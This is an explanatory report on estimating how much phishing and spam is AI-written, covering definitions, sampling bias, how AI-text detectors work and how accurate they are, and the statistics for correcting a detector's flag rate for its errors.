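# How much phishing and spam is written by AI: estimates from text detectors and what they show

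## What is being counted

Spam is mass email that nobody asked for, and phishing is email meant to trick people into giving up passwords, money or data. Until late 2022, people wrote nearly all of both, often from templates they had copied from one another. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request. Security firms, some with academic partners, have since tried to estimate how much spam and phishing such programs write.

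Published figures for the share of phishing that involves AI run from under 5% to 86%. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) put the share at under 5% in each of the first eleven months of 2025, while the security company KnowBe4 (2026) reported 86% for a six-month period that began in the autumn of that year. The periods overlap, so the passing of time does not account for the difference. Firms with different customers can be expected to disagree a little, but a seventeenfold gap suggests that they are counting different things.

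The AI in question is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. By repeating that prediction, it can write a whole email or rewrite an existing one.

### Spam, phishing and business email compromise

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam senders, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, and a message must be both unsolicited and bulk to count. Neither a job enquiry from a stranger nor a newsletter sent to subscribers is spam under this definition. "Bulk" means that the message belongs to a larger set with "substantively identical content", a test that becomes harder to apply once a language model can reword every copy. The definition does not require fraud, and some spam advertises real products.

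Phishing, unlike spam, requires fraud. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an attempt to acquire sensitive data, such as bank account numbers, through a fraudulent request in an email or on a website, by someone posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the industry's Anti-Phishing Working Group, uses a broader definition that includes schemes that plant password-stealing software on the victim's computer.

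Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud by email in which the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain money or data. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from IC3, the FBI's complaint center for internet crime, stresses cases in which the criminal first takes over a real email account. Other sources stress the impersonation, with or without a stolen account. Security firms also differ on the typical case. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, from the email-filter company Barracuda, describes a request to a senior person, such as the chief financial officer, for a wire transfer. Yet the security firm Fortra, whose figures appear in the APWG report, found that gift-card requests made up 54% of BEC scams in the second quarter of 2026 and wire transfers 17%. A text detector has much less text to analyze in a two-line request for gift cards than in a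 forged correspondence about an executive-coaching invoice, though both are BEC.

The estimated share of messages written by AI can depend on which messages a source counts. Barracuda counts spam and business email compromise (BEC) separately, so its estimate that models wrote 51% of spam by April 2025 does not directly measure AI use in BEC or in phishing generally. Baker and Cartier treat BEC as a type of phishing and exclude ordinary advertising spam.

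### No record of who wrote the words

An email includes addresses, servers and times from its delivery, but no reliable record of whether a person or an AI wrote its text. Text that a fraudster types arrives as the same kind of characters as text he pastes from a chatbot, and only he knows which it was. Researchers therefore have no ground truth, meaning true answers against which to check their measurements, for real malicious email sent since November 2022. Barracuda understates the difficulty when it says that determining whether an attack used AI is "not always straightforward".

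Victims' reports can't show how common AI use is either. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI's figures include US$8.6 billion in losses to investment scams. The bureau could confirm AI assistance for US$632 million of that, or about 7%. iTnews took the gap as a sign that most victims fail to recognize the technology, and the FBI said its AI totals might be too low. That may be right, but the figure could also be 7% if most of these scams involved no AI, and the dollar totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

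Senders occasionally forget to delete a chatbot's introductory line. *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (Jalal, Ravichandhiran and Dalela, 2026) describes an extortion email that still contained the line "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections". The paper, by three KnowBe4 analysts, calls this a direct signature of AI generation. The line is strong evidence that a model handled the text but weaker evidence that a model composed it, since it fits equally well with a fraudster who wrote the threat himself and asked the model only to format it. Such lines also can't be used to estimate the share of emails written by AI, because the emails without one include both human-written messages and model-written messages whose senders deleted it.

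Researchers can treat mail sent before November 2022 as human-written with little risk of error, because it predates ChatGPT. For later mail, every published estimate of the AI-written share is inferred from features of the messages.

### Four meanings of "AI-generated"

Suppose a fraudster wants the accounts clerk at a building firm to pay a false invoice. He could use a language model in at least four ways, and reports on phishing have used the same adjective for all of them.

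A language model can write an entire phishing email. For example, a scammer might ask it once for a polite reminder from a timber supplier that an invoice is overdue and that the bank details have changed, then send the result unedited.

A scammer might also write a fake payment reminder himself, in poor English ("invoice is not payed since two week, kindly use new account"), and ask a chatbot to correct it. Most of the phrasing is then the model's, but the plan, the facts and their order are still his. This may be more common than having the chatbot write the whole email. Barracuda found that the emails its detector attributed to language models were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. It concluded that attackers mainly use AI to refine their emails, and possibly their English, without changing their tactics. Fixing three spelling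 mistakes doesn't make the model the email's writer in any useful sense, though rewriting every sentence arguably does.

In the third possibility, the fraudster keeps an old reminder that a person wrote, word for word, and has the model build what surrounds it, such as a template in the supplier's colors with a "View invoice" button, or the fake login page behind the button. Baker and Cartier count such cases because they look for signs of AI in either the body of the email or the landing page, including descriptive labels in the page's code that the recipient never sees. Jalal and colleagues describe a convincing copy of a Microsoft 365 login page that an attacker made with a text prompt and a free account on a website builder. Microsoft's *AI vs AI detecting an AI obfuscated phishing campaign* (2025) describes an email that looked like an ordinary file-sharing notice. The attachment's name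 suggested a PDF, but the file was an SVG, an image format that can carry code. "Obfuscated" in the title refers to the disguise of the attack, not to the writing of the notice. A detector that judges only wording would correctly call the timber reminder human-written.

Some emails fall between these cases. Jalal and colleagues found a fake Walmart reward offer containing two large blocks of invented office chat about lunch orders, which the formatting code hid from the reader. They attribute the chat to a language model and say it was added to make the email look harmless to automatic scanners. Whether a detector labels this email AI-written may depend on whether it analyzes the hidden text.

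In the broadest sense of the term, the invoice email counts even if its wording and login page are old and human-made, and the fraudster used a model only to search company websites for the clerk who pays the timber bills. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026), the source of the 86% figure, calls the attacks "AI driven" and describes AI's role at every stage from reconnaissance to the malicious file. Two months later, Jalal and colleagues restated the figure as the proportion of attacks with "some level of AI assistance", which would include this email. Baker and Cartier say their analysis does not capture reconnaissance or coding.

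The definition of "AI-generated" can affect the estimate more than anything else. If fraudsters told us truthfully how they made 100 of these invoice emails, we might learn that a model wrote 10 outright, polished another 25, built only the template or login page for 15, did only the background research for 30, and played no part in the last 20. The "AI-generated" share would then be 10%, 35%, 50% or 80%, depending on how many of these uses we included, even if detectors made no mistakes.

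Press coverage tends to merge these meanings. Hale's *The vast majority of phishing attacks are now generated by AI* (2026) changed KnowBe4's "AI driven" to "generated by AI". ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) similarly applied "AI-generated" to a figure of 83% for phishing emails that use AI content in some way. Firms also do this in their own publications. Baker and Cartier refer to "AI-generated" attacks in their summary, but to emails "possibly executed via generative AI" in their account of the method.

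Text detectors are relevant to the first two versions of the invoice email. They can help estimate the AI-written share, which is the fraction of messages in a stated collection whose text a language model produced or substantially rewrote. In the imagined hundred messages, that share is 35%.

### Which emails, and what counts as one

The ideal data would be a sample of everything that criminals send, but nobody has one, because each email provider or security firm sees only the mail addressed to its own customers. Researchers instead use mail that a filter caught, or mail that got past the filter and that somebody then reported. Barracuda used unsolicited and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025 that its own systems had detected. Baker and Cartier used mail that employees reported after it got past the filters.

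These collections can give different AI-written shares even when they come from the same stream of mail. Suppose criminals send 10,000 phishing emails, of which a model wrote 1,000, or 10%. If the filter stops 95% of the human-written emails and 80% of the AI-written ones, it catches 8,550 and 800, and the AI-written share of the caught mail is 8.6%. The remaining 450 and 200 reach inboxes, where the share is 31%. If employees then report one in five of the human-written emails but only one in ten of the more polished AI-written ones, they report 90 and 20, and the share falls to 18%. These rates are invented, and real ones might shift the shares in the opposite direction, but a share from one collection can't be applied to another without knowing how filters and people treat the two kinds of text.

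Some reports of phishing also never reach APWG. The organization says some email systems block users from forwarding phishing messages to it because the systems mistake the forwarded copies for attacks. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. It is hard to say how much of that swing came from changes in what criminals sent and how much from changes in reporting.

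The AI-written share also depends on whether a study counts messages or campaigns. A campaign is a set of messages that one sender launches together for one purpose. KnowBe4 tracks a group it calls Tektite Vulture, which sent 28,491 emails in 461 campaigns in early 2026. One campaign accounted for 8,037 of those emails in one day. If a model had written only that campaign, the AI-written share of the group's output would be 28% by message and 0.2% by campaign.

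Counting campaigns keeps one large mailing from dominating the result, but it requires a rule for deciding which messages belong together. APWG counts each distinct subject line as a campaign and each distinct phishing site as an "attack", and it reported 45,156 campaigns and 425,808 attacks for June 2026. Under that rule, a sender who had a model write a new subject line for every recipient would appear to run thousands of campaigns. Grouping by link has a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the security firm Cofense: 76% of the links that began an infection appeared only once among its customers, yet 94% of those links led back to infrastructure that Cofense already knew. Grouping these messages by link would therefore produce far more separate attacks than grouping them by infrastructure. If language models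 make it easier to vary messages, AI-written campaigns will tend to split into more pieces than human-written ones, and a count by campaign will overstate their share.

### The rates

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model. Its flag rate is the fraction of messages it labels AI-written, before any correction for errors. If it labels 180 of 1,000 emails AI-written, its flag rate is 18%. The flag rate can differ from the true share of AI-written messages because detectors flag some human-written messages and miss some AI-written ones.

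The false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written messages that the detector wrongly labels as AI-written. If it labels 10 of 500 emails from before ChatGPT as AI-written, the rate is 2%. The detection rate is the fraction of AI-written messages that it labels correctly. Researchers can measure this on emails they generate with a model. If the detector identifies 160 of 200 such emails, the rate is 80%.

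Success per message is the probability that one sent message gets the response the attacker wants, such as a click, a password or a payment. If the false timber invoice goes to 1,000 clerks and 3 of them pay, success per message is 0.3%. Measuring it requires records of what recipients did, which text detectors do not collect.

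## How AI-text detectors judge an email, and how often they are wrong

A detector gives the text of an email a numerical score. There are three main ways to do this. Some detectors compare the email with labelled examples, some measure how predictable its wording is, and some have a language model rewrite it and count the changes. Researchers then choose a cut-off and count every email that scores at or above it as AI-written. Errors in this classification carry over into any estimate of the AI-written share.

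### Classifiers trained on examples

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts written by people and texts written by a language model, labels each one by source, and converts each into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs. An algorithm then finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two groups. The classifier computes the same numbers for a new email and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the email resembles the AI examples.

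Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, tried several classifiers on email. One counted words, while another ignored subject matter and computed 297 measures of style, including word length, punctuation and the frequency of verbs. They also trained a small neural network on the sequence of words without specifying which features to use. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) described a detector then in development that used an email's length and stock chatbot phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update".

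Two widely used commercial detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are also trained classifiers, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tested both in 2026. Pangram's developers say they push false positives toward zero by finding human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI-written and training it on those, a method called "hard-negative mining".

A classifier can learn any difference between the AI and human examples it is trained on, including an accidental one. If all the AI examples concern bank accounts and all the human ones concern lunch, it can score perfectly by subject alone. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which trained classifiers did well on the kind of text they had learned from but did worse on other kinds, or on text from unfamiliar models.

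### Likelihood tests

A likelihood test needs no training examples because it uses predictions that a language model already makes. At each point in an email, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text, but the product is tiny, so programs add the logarithms instead. Text from a language model usually has a higher average log probability per word than human text, since models favor likely words. But some human emails are highly predictable, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that AI wrote an email.

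Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing a text with near-copies of itself. Their program masks random two-word spans until it has covered 15% of the text, and a second model fills the gaps with plausible substitutes. After making 100 such copies, the program computes

score = log p(text) − average log p(near-copies)

where p is the probability under the model suspected of writing the text. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities. If the suspected model did write the text, most substitutions replace a likely word with a less likely one, and the score is clearly positive. In human text the substitutions can raise or lower the probability, and the score tends toward zero. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this on fake news articles from a model called GPT-NeoX, a randomly chosen AI article outscored a randomly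 chosen human one 95% of the time, against 81% for the best earlier test of this type. Researchers call that percentage the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text alone and compares each word with the alternatives that the model offered at the same point:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability expected from random choices among those alternatives. Bao and colleagues report that machine-written passages typically score about 3 and human-written ones about 0. The change also cut the computing time for one set of tests from 22 hours to about four minutes.

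The length of an email affects its score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the false timber invoice contains the phrase "your invoice is attached", and the model gave "attached" a probability of 60%, "enclosed" 30% and "below" 10%. The log probability of "attached" is then 0.69 standard deviations above the mean. A text that uses the most likely word at 5 such points scores 1.5, and one that does so at 20 points scores 3.1, because the numerator of the fraction grows in proportion to the number of words and the denominator only with its square root. A person who used the three words in the same proportions as the model would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1.5 would be unremarkable but 3.1 would be rare.

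Researchers don't know which model a criminal used, so a detector has to compute probabilities with a substitute model, which makes it somewhat less accurate. With substitute models, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 96% on text from ChatGPT and 91% on text from the newer GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also relies on how predictable the text is, and on how much that predictability varies across the text.

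### A rewriting test

Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) found in *RAIDAR* that a language model asked to rewrite a passage changed human-written text more than AI-generated text. They attribute this to models treating AI-generated text as already good. Their detector asks a model to rewrite a passage, counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the new version (the edit distance), and treats a small count as a sign that AI wrote the passage.

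A chatbot told to improve "invoice is not payed since two week" would change most of it, but it might barely change a polite reminder it had written itself. It might also barely change a reminder written by a careful human bookkeeper, which the test would then wrongly flag as AI-written. The measure is erratic for short texts, since replacing one word changes 10% of a ten-word request for gift cards but only 0.5% of a 200-word letter. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) suggests that RAIDAR was less accurate in some domains because of test items only one sentence long.

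### Choosing the cut-off

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) label a text as AI-written when the detector's score, s, is at or above a threshold, τ. The false-positive rate is the probability that a human text scores at or above τ. The miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate, is the probability that an AI text scores below τ. Raising τ never increases the false-positive rate and never reduces the miss rate.

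Bao and colleagues measured this trade-off on short stories. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human stories, and 98% with one that wrongly flagged 10%.

The same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports these rates for several detectors on the human texts in *RAID* (2024), a public benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23.2% of the human texts, while Binoculars, another likelihood-based detector, flagged none. At 0.95, Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell to 1.7%. If an estimate is published with the detector's name but not its threshold, readers can't tell how often the detector wrongly flags human text, because the threshold can change that rate more than tenfold.

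Even for one detector, the best threshold depends on the kind of text. Jabarian and Imas found that the Pangram threshold that maximized the detection rate minus the false-positive rate was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A more cautious approach is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate first, such as 1%, and then set the threshold to meet it on human-written text of the same kind. For phishing, that text would be malicious email from before ChatGPT.

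Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", for text that looks part human and part AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both wrongly flagged very few essays when only the "AI" label counted. When the study also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence verdicts, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

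### What early tests found

Early detectors were often wrong. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a language exam. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. After an AI program reworded the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

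A plausible reason is that people with a limited vocabulary rely on common words, which make text score as AI-written on a likelihood test. The test could therefore misclassify emails from a fraudster who writes careful English as a second language. Misspellings such as "payed" might prevent that error, because a language model gives them a low probability.

RAID tested 12 detectors on about 6.2 million texts generated by 11 language models, using 11 kinds of disguise such as swapped synonyms and deliberate misspellings. The texts covered eight genres, including recipes and news, but not email. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tuned each detector's threshold and tested the detector on 300 human and 300 AI texts. Most detectors were right 70% to 88% of the time, with false-positive rates of 1% to 8%.

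### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The leading commercial detectors did much better in later tests. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had each of four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to every passage. With the best threshold for each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI passages in any genre. GPTZero's worst figures were 2.4% and 7%, and Originality.ai's were 2.2% and 4.5%. An older free detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on genre.

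These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. When they set the threshold at 0.5 for every detector, Pangram still did well, flagging no human passages and missing 1% to 3% of the AI ones. Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages, but it missed 37% of the passages from Claude Opus 4.

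Epoch AI's test used newer language models and the detector versions available in June 2026. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 authors before ChatGPT was released. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages by each author and wrote a new piece in the same style, for a total of 297 imitations. For each imitation, the same model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a basic prompt of a few words, which added another 297 pieces.

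| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, basic prompt | AI text missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 10.8% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 17.8% |

The last column matters for business email compromise because a criminal who has taken over a manager's account can give a model the manager's sent mail and ask it to write a request in the same style. Epoch AI did not test email, and its results varied by genre. Each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing, but no more than 5% of the imitated fiction.

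*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports perfect scores. Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts from RAID and every text the study generated with recent models. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. RAID has been public since 2024, so a developer could have trained a detector on it.

Pangram and GPTZero have nearly perfect laboratory scores, but they agree less well on real articles of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human. Unless the 118 articles were part human and part AI, at least one detector was wrong each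 time.

Mixed authorship may explain some of the disagreement. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any of the originals. After a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those flags are errors depends on the definition of AI-written text. Lightly corrected text does not count toward the AI-written share, but a detector may flag it, so scammers who use a chatbot only to fix their grammar could push the flag rate above the true share.

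Programs called "humanizers" reword AI text to get it past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more of the AI passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. But *Why AI Detection Fails* reports that the detectors it tested caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after humanizing. Pangram's resistance to StealthGPT evidently does not extend to every method and kind of text. Fraudsters have a motive to use humanizers if they believe that mail filters penalize AI text, but these laboratory results don't show how many do.

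### Short, formal, templated and translated messages

Emails are often too short for detectors to judge reliably. In 2023 the email-security company Egress reported that most detection tools became more accurate with longer samples and often required at least 250 characters, about two or three sentences. According to BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell*, 44.9% of the phishing emails in Egress's data were shorter than that, and another 26.5% had fewer than 500 characters. Egress concluded that detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of attacks. In 2024 Barracuda also called email especially challenging because the text "can often be very short and terse".

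Detectors have improved since, but the length of a text still affects their accuracy. About 8% of the passages that Jabarian and Imas used had fewer than 50 words, or roughly 250 to 300 characters. Originality.ai returned a length error for some of them. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the short AI-written restaurant reviews, depending on which model wrote them, and Pangram missed up to 7%. On short passages, GPTZero's false-positive rate was at most 3.3% and Pangram's at most 2.5%. The samples were small, about 30 short restaurant reviews per model, so two misses would produce Pangram's 7%. GPTZero's worst miss rate on short news items was 44%, but that seems to be four passages out of nine.

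A study can exclude short messages as long as its conclusions don't cover them. The exclusion matters most for business email compromise (BEC), where an email can be just a two-line request for gift cards.

A detector that gives weight to formal wording may also flag phishing emails written by people. Barracuda observed in 2024 that AI text was often "verbose, long-winded, and overly formal". But banks and tax offices were sending long-winded, formal notices well before ChatGPT, and people who forged them copied the style.

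Templates also make emails harder to judge. In a stock phrase such as "please do not hesitate to contact us", each word after the first few is nearly certain, so a simple likelihood test gives the phrase a high score whether a person or a model typed it. Fast-DetectGPT avoids most of that error, but the phrase still provides little evidence. If the model in the invoice example had given "attached" a probability of 99%, with one alternative at 1%, the word would have been only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.69. A long email assembled from stock phrases can therefore provide as little evidence as a short one. If a detector wrongly flags a template from 2015, it will probably make the same mistake on thousands of messages based on it.

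Most tests of detectors use English text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) ran publicly available detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages as AI. That detector generally gave human text higher AI scores than AI text, so no threshold could have made it useful. Likelihood tests with thresholds set on Kazakh human writing wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of human text, but they missed much of the AI text. A security firm with customers in many countries would need to measure error rates in each language before combining the results.

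Translation also makes it harder to decide whether an email counts as AI-written. If a fraudster writes in Russian and a language model translates the message into English, the English wording is the model's, so the email arguably counts as AI-written. An email translated with software in 2019 counts as human because it is part of the pre-ChatGPT baseline, though its English may be just as smooth.

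### Why detectors do so well on emails made for the test

Several studies have tested detectors on email and reported high accuracy. Eze and Shamir generated 865 phishing emails with DeepAI, which did not refuse the task as ChatGPT had. They mixed these with three older collections: office mail from the energy company Enron, messages from Ling-Spam, and "Nigerian" scam letters that offer a share of a fortune. In each round they trained their classifiers on 600 emails of each kind and tested them on 100. The word-counting methods sorted 97% to 99.3% of the emails correctly, and a majority vote of three classifiers reached 99.5%.

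The study's design makes detection easier than it would be with real mail. Eze and Shamir read 100 of their AI emails and found that 84 either asked the recipient to verify or update an account or reported suspicious activity on one. Office mail and letters about secret fortunes differ from account warnings regardless of who writes them. The AI emails had sentences about half as long as the others, fewer numbers and almost no past-tense verbs. These traits could equally come from the language model or from the type of email. A classifier would get the same high score by recognizing account warnings, and might label a human-written one from 2015 as AI. Including human-written account warnings would have separated the two explanations.

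The AI emails in the collection also differed from real mail in length. The shortest had 280 characters, so all of them exceeded the 250-character minimum, while nearly half of Egress's phishing emails fell below it.

Other email tests have used even fewer AI examples. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reached 96% accuracy with 60 measures of style, but it used only 63 phishing emails, all written by GPT-4o. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector that identified 98.96% of model-generated phishing emails.

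Safety restrictions in the models can make such samples less realistic. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 phishing emails with ChatGPT and Llama but discarded many as unconvincing, leaving 88 for the test. Criminals can get around the restrictions with different prompts or other models, and they can edit the output before sending it. Their emails may therefore differ in style from those a researcher gets with one prompt.

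Programs that tell phishing from legitimate email, a task related to detecting AI text, can lose much of their accuracy on emails unlike those they were trained on. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, reviewed 100 papers and found that most relied on the same few collections of emails, predominantly from before 2010 and in English. Programs they trained and tested on the same collection were nearly perfect, but did worse when tested on a different one. They then generated 16,616 new emails in three languages as a harder test. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, report that older methods lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on those emails. AI-text detectors do a different job, but they can also learn the quirks of a collection instead of the signs of AI authorship.

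AI-text detectors could be tested on better data. Toth and colleagues had a language model write six versions of each of 3,300 real emails, in three lengths, with the same purpose as the original. They used these emails to test how well language models recognize phishing and spam. The same pairs could test an AI-text detector, since a human invoice scam and its AI version would have the same subject. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also matches human and AI texts in length, so that a detector cannot tell them apart by length alone.

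Even with well-matched emails, researchers can fully check only the false-positive rate on real mail, using malicious messages from before November 2022. They can't do the same for the miss rate because they have no labelled set of real AI-written phishing. The admissions study had the same problem and reported no miss rate for its applicants. Researchers can estimate a miss rate from emails they generate themselves, but its accuracy depends on how closely their prompts, models and editing match those of the criminals.

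## From flagged messages to an estimated share

If a detector labels 180 of 1,000 emails as AI-written, its flag rate is 18%. Researchers can estimate the actual AI-written share from the flag rate if they know how often the detector wrongly flags human-written emails and how often it misses AI-written ones.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

Call the AI-written share p, the detection rate t and the false-positive rate f. AI-written messages make up a fraction p of the collection, and the detector flags a fraction t of them. Human-written messages make up the other 1 − p, and it flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups of flagged messages gives the flag rate, q:

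q = pt + (1 − p)f

The right-hand side equals f + p(t − f), so subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives the share:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the detector in the example catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. Then p is (18% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 20.5%. As a check, 205 AI-written emails out of 1,000 would yield 164 correct flags, and the other 795 would yield about 16 wrong ones, for a total of 180.

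Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how many people have the disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate study, the test had caught 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected estimate was 2.4%.

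The invented cases below show how much the two error rates matter for a large flag rate and for a small one.

| Flag rate (q) | False-positive rate (f) | Detection rate (t) | Estimated share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2% | 100% | 51% |
| 52% | 2% | 90% | 57% |
| 52% | 2% | 60% | 86% |
| 5% | 1% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 4% | 90% | 1.2% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 60% multiplies the estimate by about 1.7, whatever the flag rate. That adds 35 points to a share of 51% but fewer than 3 points to a share of 4%. A higher false-positive rate mainly subtracts from the estimate. Raising it from 1% to 4% cuts the 4% share by about three-quarters, but with a flag rate of 52% and a detection rate of 90%, the same increase lowers the estimate only from 57% to 56%. An estimate that models write a few percent of phishing therefore requires a very accurate false-positive rate, while an estimate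 that they write most spam depends far more on the detection rate.

The formula gives a negative share if the flag rate is below the false-positive rate, and a share above 100% if the flag rate is above the detection rate. Edwards and colleagues point out that error rates leading to these impossible answers could not have produced the observed result, except by chance, and so can't be right for that collection. The formula also fails when t equals f, because the detector then flags both kinds of text equally often and the flag rate doesn't depend on the share of AI text.

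The error rates have to fit the messages being measured. Suppose models wrote 30% of a firm's long emails and 30% of its short ones, and the detector catches 90% of the long AI-written emails but only 60% of the short ones. With a false-positive rate of 2% for both, the detector would flag 28% of the long emails and 19% of the short ones. The whole gap comes from the detector, but a reader might conclude that criminals use AI more for long messages. The remedy is to correct each group with its own error rates before comparing or combining them.

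### A lower bound without the detection rate

Researchers can check only one of the two error rates, f, on real malicious mail, as Barracuda and its academic partners did. In the 52% example, with f at 2% and t unknown, the AI-written share could be anything from 51% to 100%, though the lower end of that range is still informative.

Rearranging the formula gives q − f = p(t − f). Since t and f are both between 0 and 1, t − f is at most 1, so p is at least q − f. With a flag rate of 52% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the AI-written share must be at least 50%. Any AI-written messages the detector missed would make the true share larger.

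*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies the same argument to words that language models use unusually often, and adds a slightly higher bound, (q − f)/(1 − f). In the example this is 51%, the same as with a perfect detection rate. The simpler bound is slightly lower because it subtracts false positives as if every message were human-written.

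Both bounds assume that the false-positive rate has not risen since researchers measured it. If it has fallen, the bounds still hold but are lower than they need to be. If it has risen from 2% to 10%, a share of 47% could produce a flag rate of 52%, and the claim of "at least 50%" would be false. The bounds are also uncertain because both the flag rate and the false-positive rate have sampling error. Ten wrong flags among 500 old emails suggest a false-positive rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

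The raw flag rate can overstate the share of AI-written messages, so it is not a lower bound. In a collection with no AI-written messages, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would still flag about 2% of them. The flag rate is too high when wrong flags outnumber misses. With f at 2% and t at 90%, wrong flags and misses are equal in number when the share is about 17%, so the flag rate overstates smaller shares and understates larger ones. In the last row of the table, the flag rate is more than four times the share.

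### Fifty templates are not a thousand emails

Even perfect error rates leave sampling error, the chance difference between the collection and the wider stream of mail that it represents. The usual measure is the standard error, which for a fraction q of n independent messages is

√(q(1 − q) / n)

For 1,000 messages and a flagged fraction near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The correction increases it because it divides by t − f, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the standard error rises to 2.7 points.

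Uncertainty about the error rates makes the estimated share more uncertain. In the HIV example, the 2.4% estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it is compatible with zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

Spam poses a further problem because many messages are near-identical copies. Suppose a collection of 1,000 emails consists of 50 templates with 20 copies each. Copies of a template share an origin and will get nearly the same detector score, so the collection holds about as much information as 50 independent emails. If the estimated share is near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points and the 95% range is roughly 36% to 64%. Treating all 1,000 messages as independent would give a range of 47% to 53%.

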